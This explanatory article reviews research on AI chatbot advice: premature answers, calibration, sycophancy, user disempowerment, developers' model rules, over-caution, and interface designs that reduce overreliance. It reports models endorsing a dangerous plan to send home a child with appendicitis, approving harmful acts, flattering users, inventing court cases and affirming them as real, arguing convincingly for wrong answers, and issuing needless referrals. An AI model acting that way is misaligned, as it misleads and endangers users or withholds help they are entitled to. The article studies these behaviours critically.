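| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the questions with no right option and best on the misleading queries, so a single test can't show whether a model will hold back when it should. In one misleading query, a five-year-old had three days of pain and fever with clear signs of appendicitis, and the user wanted notes for sending the child home with antibiotics. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused, but the other four models went along with the plan.

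The figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. The ordinary prompt for the open-ended tests asked for a "clear, direct" response, which encourages the behaviour the researchers counted as a failure. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 also judged the replies, including their own. Their labels agreed well, but two models can make the same mistakes. Three of the five models date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

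In the health conversations, the models gave advice without suitable urgency in an average of 19% of cases where the question lacked important details but contained signs of an emergency. They answered without seeking clarification in 81% of cases where important details were missing but nothing sounded dangerous. Some of those direct answers may have been sensible, since a clarifying question isn't worth asking when an error would do little harm. But whether a case sounds harmless depends on what the user chose to mention. For example, Bowen Wan's first question, about lowering a dose before job interviews, contained no sign of an emergency.

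The safety instruction for the multiple-choice questions included the claim that "it is always safer to withhold judgment than to guess". This is wrong as a general rule, because it fails for the patient with the growing mole and for any question where a delay does more harm than an error. The instruction still did little damage. On intact questions, the accuracy of four models fell by about one percentage point on average, although Grok 3, which became much more cautious, lost more. In health conversations that already contained enough detail, the models asked for more or urged the user to seek care 3.5% of the time on average, both with and without the instruction.

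A few sentences in a system prompt can prevent some premature answers, but not most of them. Users are unlikely to compensate for the rest, because an AI's answer makes them less willing to say "I don't know."

### How sure the AI should sound

When the AI does answer, it also conveys how much to rely on the answer. The usual standard is calibration, which means that stated confidence matches how often the AI is right. For example, about 80% of the diagnoses it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Calibration is necessary but not sufficient, because an AI that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

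Chatbots mostly express confidence in words, which people interpret very differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped to write the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Numbers remove this ambiguity but can suggest a precision that the AI doesn't have, since a model may write "87%" without any record of similar cases to base it on. David Budescu and colleagues found that readers of climate reports came closer to the intended meaning when a numerical range appeared beside the phrase, which suggests using both.

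Expressions of doubt seem to have more effect when the AI uses the first person. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and became more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect. First-person doubt is worth using where the model is more likely to be wrong. If it appeared in every reply, it would also make people less likely to accept right answers, and they would soon stop noticing it.

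Without such signals, people tend to overestimate how accurate models are. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported this in 2025 among people reading a model's default explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate. A chatbot's usual fluent, thorough style may therefore encourage overreliance even when no sentence is false.

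### Why calibrated confidence can still mislead

A deeper problem is that calibration holds only on average. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a sensible person can make worse decisions than necessary even with a perfectly calibrated AI, because she also has her own view of the case.

Suppose an AI estimates the chance that a treatment will benefit each of 200 patients, and always reports either 40% or 60%. A doctor has examined the same patients and is either doubtful or hopeful about each one.

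| Patients who would benefit | AI reports 40% | AI reports 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor doubtful | 20 of 50 (40%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Doctor hopeful | 20 of 50 (40%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| All patients | 40 of 100 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

The bottom row shows that the AI is perfectly calibrated. The doctor's judgement is informative too, since 62% of the patients she is hopeful about would benefit, compared with 36% of the others. But when she is doubtful, a higher number from the AI means a lower chance of benefit. This could happen if her doubts about the 60% group came from information the AI didn't have, such as how frail the patients looked, while her doubts about the 40% group came from the same scan the AI had used.

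Suppose treatment is worthwhile when more than 35% of such patients would benefit. The best policy is then to treat everyone except the 40 patients for whom the doctor is doubtful and the AI reports 60%. No sensible doctor would discover this policy from the AI's numbers, because if she is willing to treat a patient despite her doubts when the AI reports 40%, she will surely treat a similar patient when it reports 60%.

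Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose calibrating the AI separately for each level of the decision-maker's own confidence. In the example, the AI would report 40% or 30% to the doubtful doctor and 40% or 80% to the hopeful one. A higher number would then always mean a better chance, and relying more on higher numbers would lead to the best decisions. Their result also explains why Kailas Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people sometimes decide better with uncalibrated confidence values than with calibrated ones.

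The theory was tested on data from four tasks in which people made yes-or-no judgements with an AI's help. People made better decisions on the tasks where the AI's confidence fitted their own more closely, but the tasks differed in other ways too, so this evidence is only suggestive. The method requires people to state their confidence before seeing the AI's, and it needs enough past cases to calibrate each confidence level. A hospital could meet these conditions for a common test, but a chatbot advising a stranger on her marriage could not.

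### Whether to agree with the user

Users who ask for advice often indicate which answer they would like. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models gave that answer. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 statements describing harmful acts such as deception or forgery, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all 2,000 posters to be in the wrong, but the models approved of what the poster had done in 51% of cases. The models also approved of the harmful acts in 47% of cases.

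On the general requests, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models endorsed it "48% more". This appears to mean 48 percentage points more, or about 87% of the time, because the same chart reports the 51% on the Reddit posts as a difference from a human rate of zero. Approval isn't always a mistake, and the forum's verdicts reflect the views of the people who use it. Some of the models, including GPT-4o, are also old.

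Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested whether such approval affects judgement. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight turns with a chatbot that either flattered them or did not. Those who were flattered rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those who were not, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

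A warm, human tone made no significant difference to these effects, and neither did telling people that the same flattering reply came from a person. The second result is only partial evidence on whether people defer more to AI than to human advisers, because the replies contained opinions about a dispute, not false facts.

The experiments compared flattery with criticism but didn't include a group that received no advice, so they can't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. In the third experiment, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some participants may have owed no apology. Cheng and colleagues also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not what they later did.

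The finding still matters for design because people preferred the flattering replies. They rated these replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its models on users' ratings will therefore tend to make them more flattering. In an exploratory analysis, the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. Before giving an opinion, the chatbot could try to correct for this by asking how the other person would describe the argument.

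### Advice that replaces the user's judgement

When an AI flatters users, they keep the opinion they already had. An AI can also supply an opinion or a decision they would otherwise have formed themselves. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for both in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and Claude models classified the conversations so that people did not have to read private exchanges.

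They count a person as disempowered by a conversation if it leads her to false beliefs, to value judgements that aren't really her own, or to actions that don't fit her values. The nurse who is thinking of leaving her job could suffer any of these. The chatbot might assure her that her manager is plotting against her. It might call the manager "toxic" and tell her she deserves better, before she has worked out what she wants from a job. Or it might write a bitter resignation letter, which she sends unchanged and later regrets.

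A conversation seldom reveals someone's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for such harm. They found severe potential for false beliefs in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), and severe potential for the other two kinds of harm was rarer. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health, and under 1% of those on software.

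The AI most often agreed with what the user already believed. Next most often, it offered false precision, such as exact details about things nobody could know. It rarely invented facts outright. In some conversations about dating, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, it wrote messages word for word and told users how many hours to wait before sending them.

In 0.048% of conversations, there was evidence that the user had acted on a false belief. In 0.018%, or about 270 conversations, there was evidence that the user had acted in a way that didn't fit their values. Some of these users had sent messages the AI drafted and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Users who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them. These rates are probably too low, since people who regret following advice may never return to tell the chatbot.

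The rates of potential harm are less certain than their decimal places make them look. The classifier came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels, so a "moderate" case that it called "severe" would count as a success. It is also hard to tell harmful dependence from convenience by reading one conversation. Someone who lets a chatbot write a thank-you note to a colleague, for example, has probably lost nothing, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to an adviser can be reasonable.

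In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. A designer who wants to protect users' judgement therefore can't rely on their ratings. The designer could have the chatbot ask users what matters to them before it says what to do. For example, when the nurse asks for a resignation letter, the chatbot could first ask what she wants her manager to understand.

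### Other people, reversibility and referral

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) found no sign that people become more careful about AI advice as more depends on it. They asked a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice.

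The rate at which people followed advice did not differ reliably between low-stakes and high-stakes advice, where stakes meant how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming the suggested action was. More than 60% followed advice with high or very high stakes. Even among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% did so. These figures are self-reported, and 59.5% of the control group, who had only chatted about hobbies, also said they had followed advice. Some people probably counted things they would have done anyway.

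Following the advice brought no lasting gain in well-being compared with talking about hobbies, so people's readiness to follow advice is poor evidence that it helps them. The advice may still have been useful. It came from a single conversation, the trial had no group without a chatbot, and good advice about a pension might not change anyone's mood within three weeks.

A filter checked every message of advice, and only 0.09% were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 people would have seen at least one such message. Instructing the model to be safe did not reliably reduce the number of these messages, so the filter was more effective here than the prompt.

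If users don't become more careful as the stakes rise, the AI needs to be more careful instead. It needs information about who else is involved, because the decision may affect them and because the AI has only the user's account. When a user describes a quarrel with his sister, the AI can comment on what he did and said, but it has no basis for calling her a narcissist.

The AI's advice should also depend on whether the user can undo the step. A reversible step can be a good way to learn more, so the nurse might ask for a month's unpaid leave before resigning. If the step is irreversible, it is often better to suggest a safe way to wait. Someone who wants to stop a seizure medicine could keep taking the current dose while asking the neurologist about alternatives.

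Referral makes sense when a professional can do something the AI can't, such as examine the patient, order a test, check the records or change a prescription. A useful referral includes how soon to go and what to do in the meantime. In one HealthBench conversation, a patient described recurring hand tremors. Under the ordinary prompt, Grok 3 listed possible causes at length. With the safety instruction, it mentioned them briefly, recommended an examination and explained which symptoms would need emergency care. Handler and colleagues report that the response's score against the doctors' criteria rose from 0.08 to 0.75.

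More context makes advice more persuasive as well as better informed. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, giving the model personal details raised the share of people who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. People whose chatbot had these details also reported higher well-being than those whose chatbot lacked them, but the same details will also make a chatbot more convincing when it is wrong.

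### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish rules on these matters. OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revises every few months, sets out named rules with examples. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, mostly explains the values Anthropic wants Claude to hold and leaves more to Claude's judgement. The OpenAI column below combines rules from the February 2025 Model Spec with a later addition on dependence.

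| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | State assumptions and ask when appropriate | Ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous |
| Uncertainty | Express it | Convey neither more nor less confidence than the model has |
| Flattery | Don't be sycophantic | Be tactful, but give honest opinions even when they are unwelcome |
| Medical, legal and financial questions | Give information without regulated advice | Help frankly, as a knowledgeable friend would, and know when to refer |
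| Dependence on the AI | Support the user's ties to other people | Avoid reliance that the user would not endorse on reflection |

The two documents differ most on professional advice. OpenAI's rule separates information from advice that normally requires a licence. Anthropic wants Claude to engage with the person's specific problem, which is more useful when the advice is right but riskier when it is wrong. For a question like Wan's, both support giving a frank warning and referring her to her neurologist.

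OpenAI's rules also differ in how easily someone can override them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the levels in the February 2025 version. Asking questions and expressing uncertainty were guidelines, the weakest level, which users and companies building on the model could change. Users could also switch off the rule against flattery, but only the company building the product could lift the restriction on regulated advice. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* places the section on real-world ties, added in October 2025, at the root level, which nobody can override in a conversation. OpenAI has therefore protected users more firmly against emotional dependence than against overconfident answers, although an overconfident answer about a medicine can do at least as much harm.

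The August 2026 update clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Under another rule, from September 2025, AI agents (systems that act on a user's behalf) should prefer reversible actions. It would make sense to extend this rule to advice, since a person who follows a chatbot's plan can take just as many irreversible actions as an agent can.

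Publishing rules for a model doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec a formal framework for how models should behave, but adds that it is partly a target and that OpenAI doesn't claim its models already meet it. As her family describes them, the replies Wan received in January 2026 are hard to reconcile with the rules on flattery and regulated advice.

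*SpecEval* (2025) measured how well 16 models followed their developers' rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution 84% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's Spec 79% of the time, with lower scores on regulated advice. In each case the judge was a model from the same company, and both of the tested models are now old. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) announced OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow the Spec. Such tests are more informative than the rules, particularly when people outside the company can repeat them.

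### The cost of too much caution

Caution can also hurt people. In the earlier example, referral had the lowest expected loss, 15 units, when an error caused a loss of 1,000. That assumed the user would see a professional. Suppose half of the users can't get an appointment, decide on their own and are wrong 30% of the time. Their expected loss is 300, which raises the average for all users to about 158. Answering immediately has an expected loss of 100, and asking one question first has an expected loss of 22, so both would be better than referral. A chatbot that tells everyone to see a doctor may protect its maker from complaints but leave people who can't see one worse off.

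Needless warnings also make people less likely to heed the necessary ones. If a chatbot recommends a doctor for every headache, a user has little reason to take that advice seriously when it matters, much as the clinicians in Nairobi would have learned to ignore an oversensitive alert. When OpenAI updated one of its models in March 2026, it said in the release notes that it had reduced unnecessary caveats and dead ends in response to user feedback. This may well have improved the model, but users also prefer flattery, so we can't tell from their feedback which caveats were unnecessary.

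Handler and colleagues offer some evidence that instructing a chatbot to be cautious need not cause many needless referrals. But they scored replies and did not follow people, so their tests could not show whether caution leads people to give up on the chatbot, go to a worse source or put off a necessary decision. A fair measure of the harms of caution would include those outcomes.

A separate objection is that caution can be paternalistic, even when it would improve someone's health. Adults are entitled to take risks with their own lives, and Anthropic's constitution generally favours the user's autonomy when a legal activity endangers only the user. This is a good reason for a chatbot not to lecture people or hide information from them. It is a much weaker reason to help carry out a dangerous plan, and no reason to give false reassurance, since people can't choose a risk they don't know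 about.

The objection is also weaker when others would be harmed, or when the user's judgement is impaired. About one in 300 of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Wan reportedly told ChatGPT about confusion and lapses of awareness while she was reducing her dose. By then, respect for her original choice was a poor reason to continue with the plan, because she may no longer have been well enough to reconsider it.

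## Giving people a way to check the advice

No matter how cautious a chatbot's instructions are, it will give users some wrong answers, and the harm depends on whether users notice them. For years, the standard proposal was to have the AI explain its answers. The idea was that a doctor who could see why the software suspected melanoma would notice when the reasons made no sense and overrule it.

### Why explanations disappointed

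In early experiments, people who received AI advice with explanations often decided better than people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in the earlier experiments they reviewed, the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their scores, even if it didn't help them spot its mistakes.

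Bansal's team therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive, or to answer the law school admission questions described earlier. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that most influenced the AI's verdict. Everyone who had the AI's help also saw its stated confidence, so comparing those who saw explanations with those who didn't shows what the explanations added.

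The explanations did not measurably improve decisions beyond showing people the AI's recommendation and confidence. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw the highlighted words reached 88%. Explaining the recommended answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, both on the beer reviews and on the law school questions. Replacing the software's highlights with ones picked by a researcher did not significantly improve decisions either.

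The book reviews were a partial exception, because explaining the recommended answer improved people's accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone would have got those cases right, so Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants noticed some obvious errors and became wary.

They also tested an AI that argued for one answer when it was confident and for both answers when it was unsure. People agreed with it less often when it was unsure, as intended, but their final decisions did not improve. Doubting the AI improves a decision only if the person can then find the right answer.

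### When an explanation makes checking easier

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues think explanations failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. Someone who reads an argument for one answer to a law school question still has to think through the question to know whether the argument is sound. When checking takes that much work, many people accept the answer without doing it.

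One study tested this idea with mazes that had four possible exits. The AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. One group saw only its answer, while another also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people could catch the error by following the route, without solving the maze themselves.

The drawn route reduced how often people accepted a wrong answer on mazes 50 squares wide, but made no clear difference on mazes 10 or 25 squares wide. Describing the same route in words ("left, up, right") worked less well than drawing it, and no better than giving no explanation. In a small follow-up, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer.

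Explanations can reduce overreliance, but mazes are an unusually favourable case. The route is a complete proof that anyone can check by eye, and every wrong answer had a visible flaw. If an AI says a mole is harmless because its border is regular, a patient who can't judge borders has no way to check. A calculation with its steps written out is easier to check, as is a proposed dose shown beside the maximum on the medicine's label.

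### What a check costs and what it saves

Vasconcelos and colleagues treat checking as a choice in which people weigh effort against reward, often without being aware of it. In simplified form, a person checks when:

cost of checking < chance of catching an error × loss avoided

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and an uncaught error wastes 30. If the chance of catching an error is 10%, checking saves 3 minutes on average, so it is worthwhile. If the chance is 2%, checking saves only 0.6 minutes on average, which is less time than the check takes. The break-even point is just under 7%.

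Checks can miss errors, so the chance of catching an error is lower than the chance that the advice is wrong. Suppose the advice is wrong 10% of the time, each error wastes 30 minutes, and a check takes 2 minutes. The check is worth doing if it catches every error, because it saves 3 minutes on average, but not if it catches only half of them and saves 1.5. Designers can therefore encourage checking by helping people catch more errors as well as by making checks quicker.

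People also have to estimate these chances, and a fluent answer may make an error seem less likely than it is. For someone thinking of stopping a seizure medicine, the possible harm is so large that calling the neurologist is worthwhile even if the advice is very probably right, but a person who feels sure of the advice won't call.

Under the rule, people will check a more reliable AI less. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10 cases out of 100, and its users spend 200 minutes checking every answer and catch every error. A better version is wrong in only two cases, so they stop checking. They now lose 60 minutes to errors instead of spending 200 on checks, but they make two wrong decisions where before they made none. If each wrong decision also harms a patient, the better AI has made the process more dangerous.

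This follows from arithmetic. The maze experiments didn't test it because they kept the AI's accuracy fixed, but it fits Shaw and Nave's finding that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong advice.

The rule also implies that people check too little when someone else bears the loss. Suppose a clerk uses an AI to assess benefit claims. An error means 600 minutes of phone calls and appeals for the applicant, but only 10 minutes of corrections for the clerk. A two-minute check with a 2% chance of catching an error saves the applicant 12 minutes on average and the clerk 12 seconds. The check is worth doing, but the clerk has little reason to do it. The office could shorten the check to under 12 seconds, or make an error matter at least ten times as much to the clerk. It could also set aside paid time for checking and audit whether it happens.

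Some evidence suggests that a larger reward encourages people to check. In another maze experiment, 114 people earned 1 cent for each right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when more money was at stake. They did not learn during this part whether their answers were right, so the money itself seems to have mattered.

### Linked sources and visible contradictions

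Chatbots usually give an answer with a paragraph of supporting detail, and many add links. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, separated the effects of these features. They gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional AI answered every question and was right half the time. Participants saw its answer alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both.

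| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links alone were more useful because people accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

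Whether to leave out the explanation depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose the AI were right in 90 cases out of 100 and the acceptance rates stayed the same. Adding an explanation to the links would lead people to accept about six more right answers and one more wrong one. Links alone would be safer only if accepting a wrong answer did more than about seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. But the rates might well change with a better AI. The researchers also chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly, so the wrong answers were unusually tempting.

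Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations in it were about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. People accepted the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not.

The contradictions arose by chance on three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference. About seven in ten people still accepted the answer with the contradiction in front of them. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions, which would serve the same purpose as the blue line in the maze. However, a model that contradicts itself less often would leave fewer of these clues.

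### Sources that nobody opens

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one on each of the four questions that had them. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but didn't open them. Those who opened links may have been more careful to begin with.

The cost-benefit rule helps explain why so few people opened the links. People spent about two minutes on questions where they opened a link and one minute on the others. Everyone received the same $3.75 however well they answered, so the extra minute earned them nothing. In a preliminary study, 16 people used ChatGPT while describing their thoughts to a researcher, and they opened links far more often. The researcher's presence may have made them more diligent.

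All the links in the main experiment led to real and relevant pages, which isn't always true of chatbots' links. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues examined four AI search engines and found that the cited pages fully supported only about half of the engines' sentences, and that about a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they accompanied. Today's systems may do better, but an unsupported citation can be worse than none, because a link can make people more confident in an answer even if they don't open it. Several of Kim's participants said that links made an answer seem more credible.

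The check also has to be independent of the advice. In 2023 a New York court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered that it was. That check took seconds but was unlikely to catch the error. Searching a legal database would have taken a few minutes and would probably have shown that the cases were fake.

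### Evidence on the same screen

Checking one sentence is slow when the evidence is a link to a forty-page report. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence easier to reach by putting two short documents on the same screen as the AI's verdict, each one click away. They asked 208 people to assess the AI's verdicts on eight claims, one of which was that a windmill never produces as much energy as it took to build. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants could either use the AI's verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

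Of Warren's participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. They used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, so they could tell right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well. Kim's participants accepted far more wrong answers, but the comparison is unfair because they had to choose an answer, while Warren's participants could ask for more research without having to do it.

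Warren's team also varied the explanation. One group saw no explanation and used 35.5% of the wrong verdicts. A second saw an explanation of the verdict and used 39.5%, and a third saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain and used 32.1%. These differences could be due to chance. The explanations did lead people to read less, with 55% to 57% of those who saw one opening every document, compared with 83% of those who saw none.

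Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations don't necessarily cause overreliance when people can see the evidence. That is plausible, although a modest effect could easily go undetected in groups of about 70 people. They also say that access to the evidence enabled people to assess the AI successfully. The experiment can't establish this because it had no comparison group without the evidence.

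While preparing the experiment, the researchers first gave people unlimited time to decide whether each claim was true. People concentrated on the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and set a time limit. If the evidence is short and clear, the AI's verdict may add little.

The documents didn't name their sources, and participants tried to guess how reliable the documents were, often treating statistics as a sign of reliability. Unreliable sources can contain statistics too, so a real product should say where its evidence comes from. It should also let people look beyond the documents the AI selected. If the AI retrieved only material that supports its mistake, a person could read all of it and still not find the error.

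### Evidence for and against each option

An AI can also present evidence on several options without choosing one. Tim Miller, a computer scientist, calls this "evaluative AI" and describes it in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The AI may first filter out unlikely options. The decision-maker then picks one of the rest to examine, and the AI gives the evidence for and against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that does this for photographs of possible skin cancers.

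Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, calculate how strongly each clue supports an option:

weight of evidence = log (how common the clue is if the option is true ÷ how common it is if the option is false)

A positive weight supports the option and a negative one counts against it. Suppose an irregular border appears in 60% of melanomas and 15% of harmless moles, so that it favours melanoma by four to one. If 20% of melanomas and 60% of harmless moles have stayed the same for years, that clue favours a harmless mole by three to one. If the two clues are related only through the diagnosis, together they favour melanoma by four to three. The doctor still has to consider how common melanoma is among such patients, but she can see that the clues are nearly balanced, which she couldn't tell from the word "refer" alone. She can also disregard a clue she knows to be irrelevant,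 such as thick hair in the photograph.

Le's team tested the approach by asking people whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the AI's recommendation and the evidence for it, another saw only that evidence, and a third saw evidence on all three prices. The third group made better decisions than the other two. It also over-relied on the AI less than the first group did, but under-relied slightly more. No group worked without AI, so the experiment doesn't show that the evidence was better than no help at all.

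*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) included such a group and got a less favourable result. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age and education. The table gives the participants' Brier scores, which measure the average squared gap between the estimate and the truth. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25.

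| Help from the AI | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence only on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative AI group, which had to request the evidence, had the worst average score, but the differences in accuracy could all be due to chance. All three groups with evidence were reliably slower than people with no help or only a recommendation. When participants described how they had decided, those working alone mentioned an average of 3.1 of the 20 facts, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative group. Showing evidence may therefore narrow what people consider, much as a recommendation can.

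The two studies may disagree partly because they presented the evidence differently. Le's participants saw some evidence by default, while Kornowicz's had to click for it, and only 63% did so every time. His group that saw the evidence automatically scored slightly better than people without help, though again not reliably. Each person also made only four estimates, so the averages are noisy.

Miller intended evaluative AI for serious, infrequent decisions, which usually call for expertise, but both experiments used members of the public. There isn't yet a good case for replacing recommendations with it in every setting. It seems most worth trying with experts who have time to weigh several options.

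### Arguments for any answer

People should be wary of ChatGPT's explanations because it can argue for both right and wrong answers. For each question, Kim's team asked it why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct, and it wrote a supporting argument both times. When there were no links, participants rated how well a response justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. So they couldn't tell whether an answer was right from how convincing its explanation seemed.

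People may also think that an explanation describes how the AI reached its answer. In the preliminary study, nine of the 16 participants interpreted ChatGPT's responses at least partly this way. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the process behind the answer. Researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it matches that process.

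An explanation can help people check an answer even if it isn't faithful to how the AI reached that answer. The route through the maze would be just as good a proof if someone else had drawn it. Faithfulness matters when the decision-maker needs to know what influenced the AI. If a recruiter wants to know whether an applicant's name affected a score, the AI could give a sensible account of the applicant's experience and leave out the name's influence. A better check is to submit the same application under several names and compare the scores.

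## Making people pause before they commit

A source or a worked calculation helps only people who stop to look at it, and most of Kim's participants never opened a link. Designers can add a pause through cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt experts before they act on a first impression.

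| Step | Intended effect | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the advice | People form their own view and notice when the AI disagrees | They enter anything to get to the advice |
| A delay before the advice | People start on the problem while they wait | They look at something else |
| Advice on request only | People try alone first and attend to advice they asked for | They ask every time, or never |
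| A partial explanation to complete | People follow the reasoning because they need it to reach the answer | They ignore the advice as too much work |
| A prompt to consider the opposite | People look for evidence against the advice | They write the same objection each time |
| A second confirmation | People notice a slip before it takes effect | They click through out of habit |
| A trial or undo period | People can reverse a step once they see its results | The harm comes before they notice it |

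Confirmations and undo periods come after people have decided, so they mostly help people correct slips or change their minds. The other steps are meant to change how people decide.

### The 2021 experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran the founding experiment on cognitive forcing with AI advice. They argued that people form a general impression of how good the AI is and rarely examine each recommendation, and that the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression.

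The analysis covered 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour, choosing both from lists of about ten. A simulated AI was right on 75% of the questions. When it was wrong, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing an ingredient that contained few.

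Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, with an explanation and sometimes the AI's confidence. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. Another group had no AI. Each person tried two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
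| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Made the best full replacement, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Made the best full replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The forcing steps reduced overreliance when people were choosing which ingredient to remove. For the full replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be due to chance. On questions where the AI was wrong, people with a forcing step still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall scores were about the same with and without the forcing steps.

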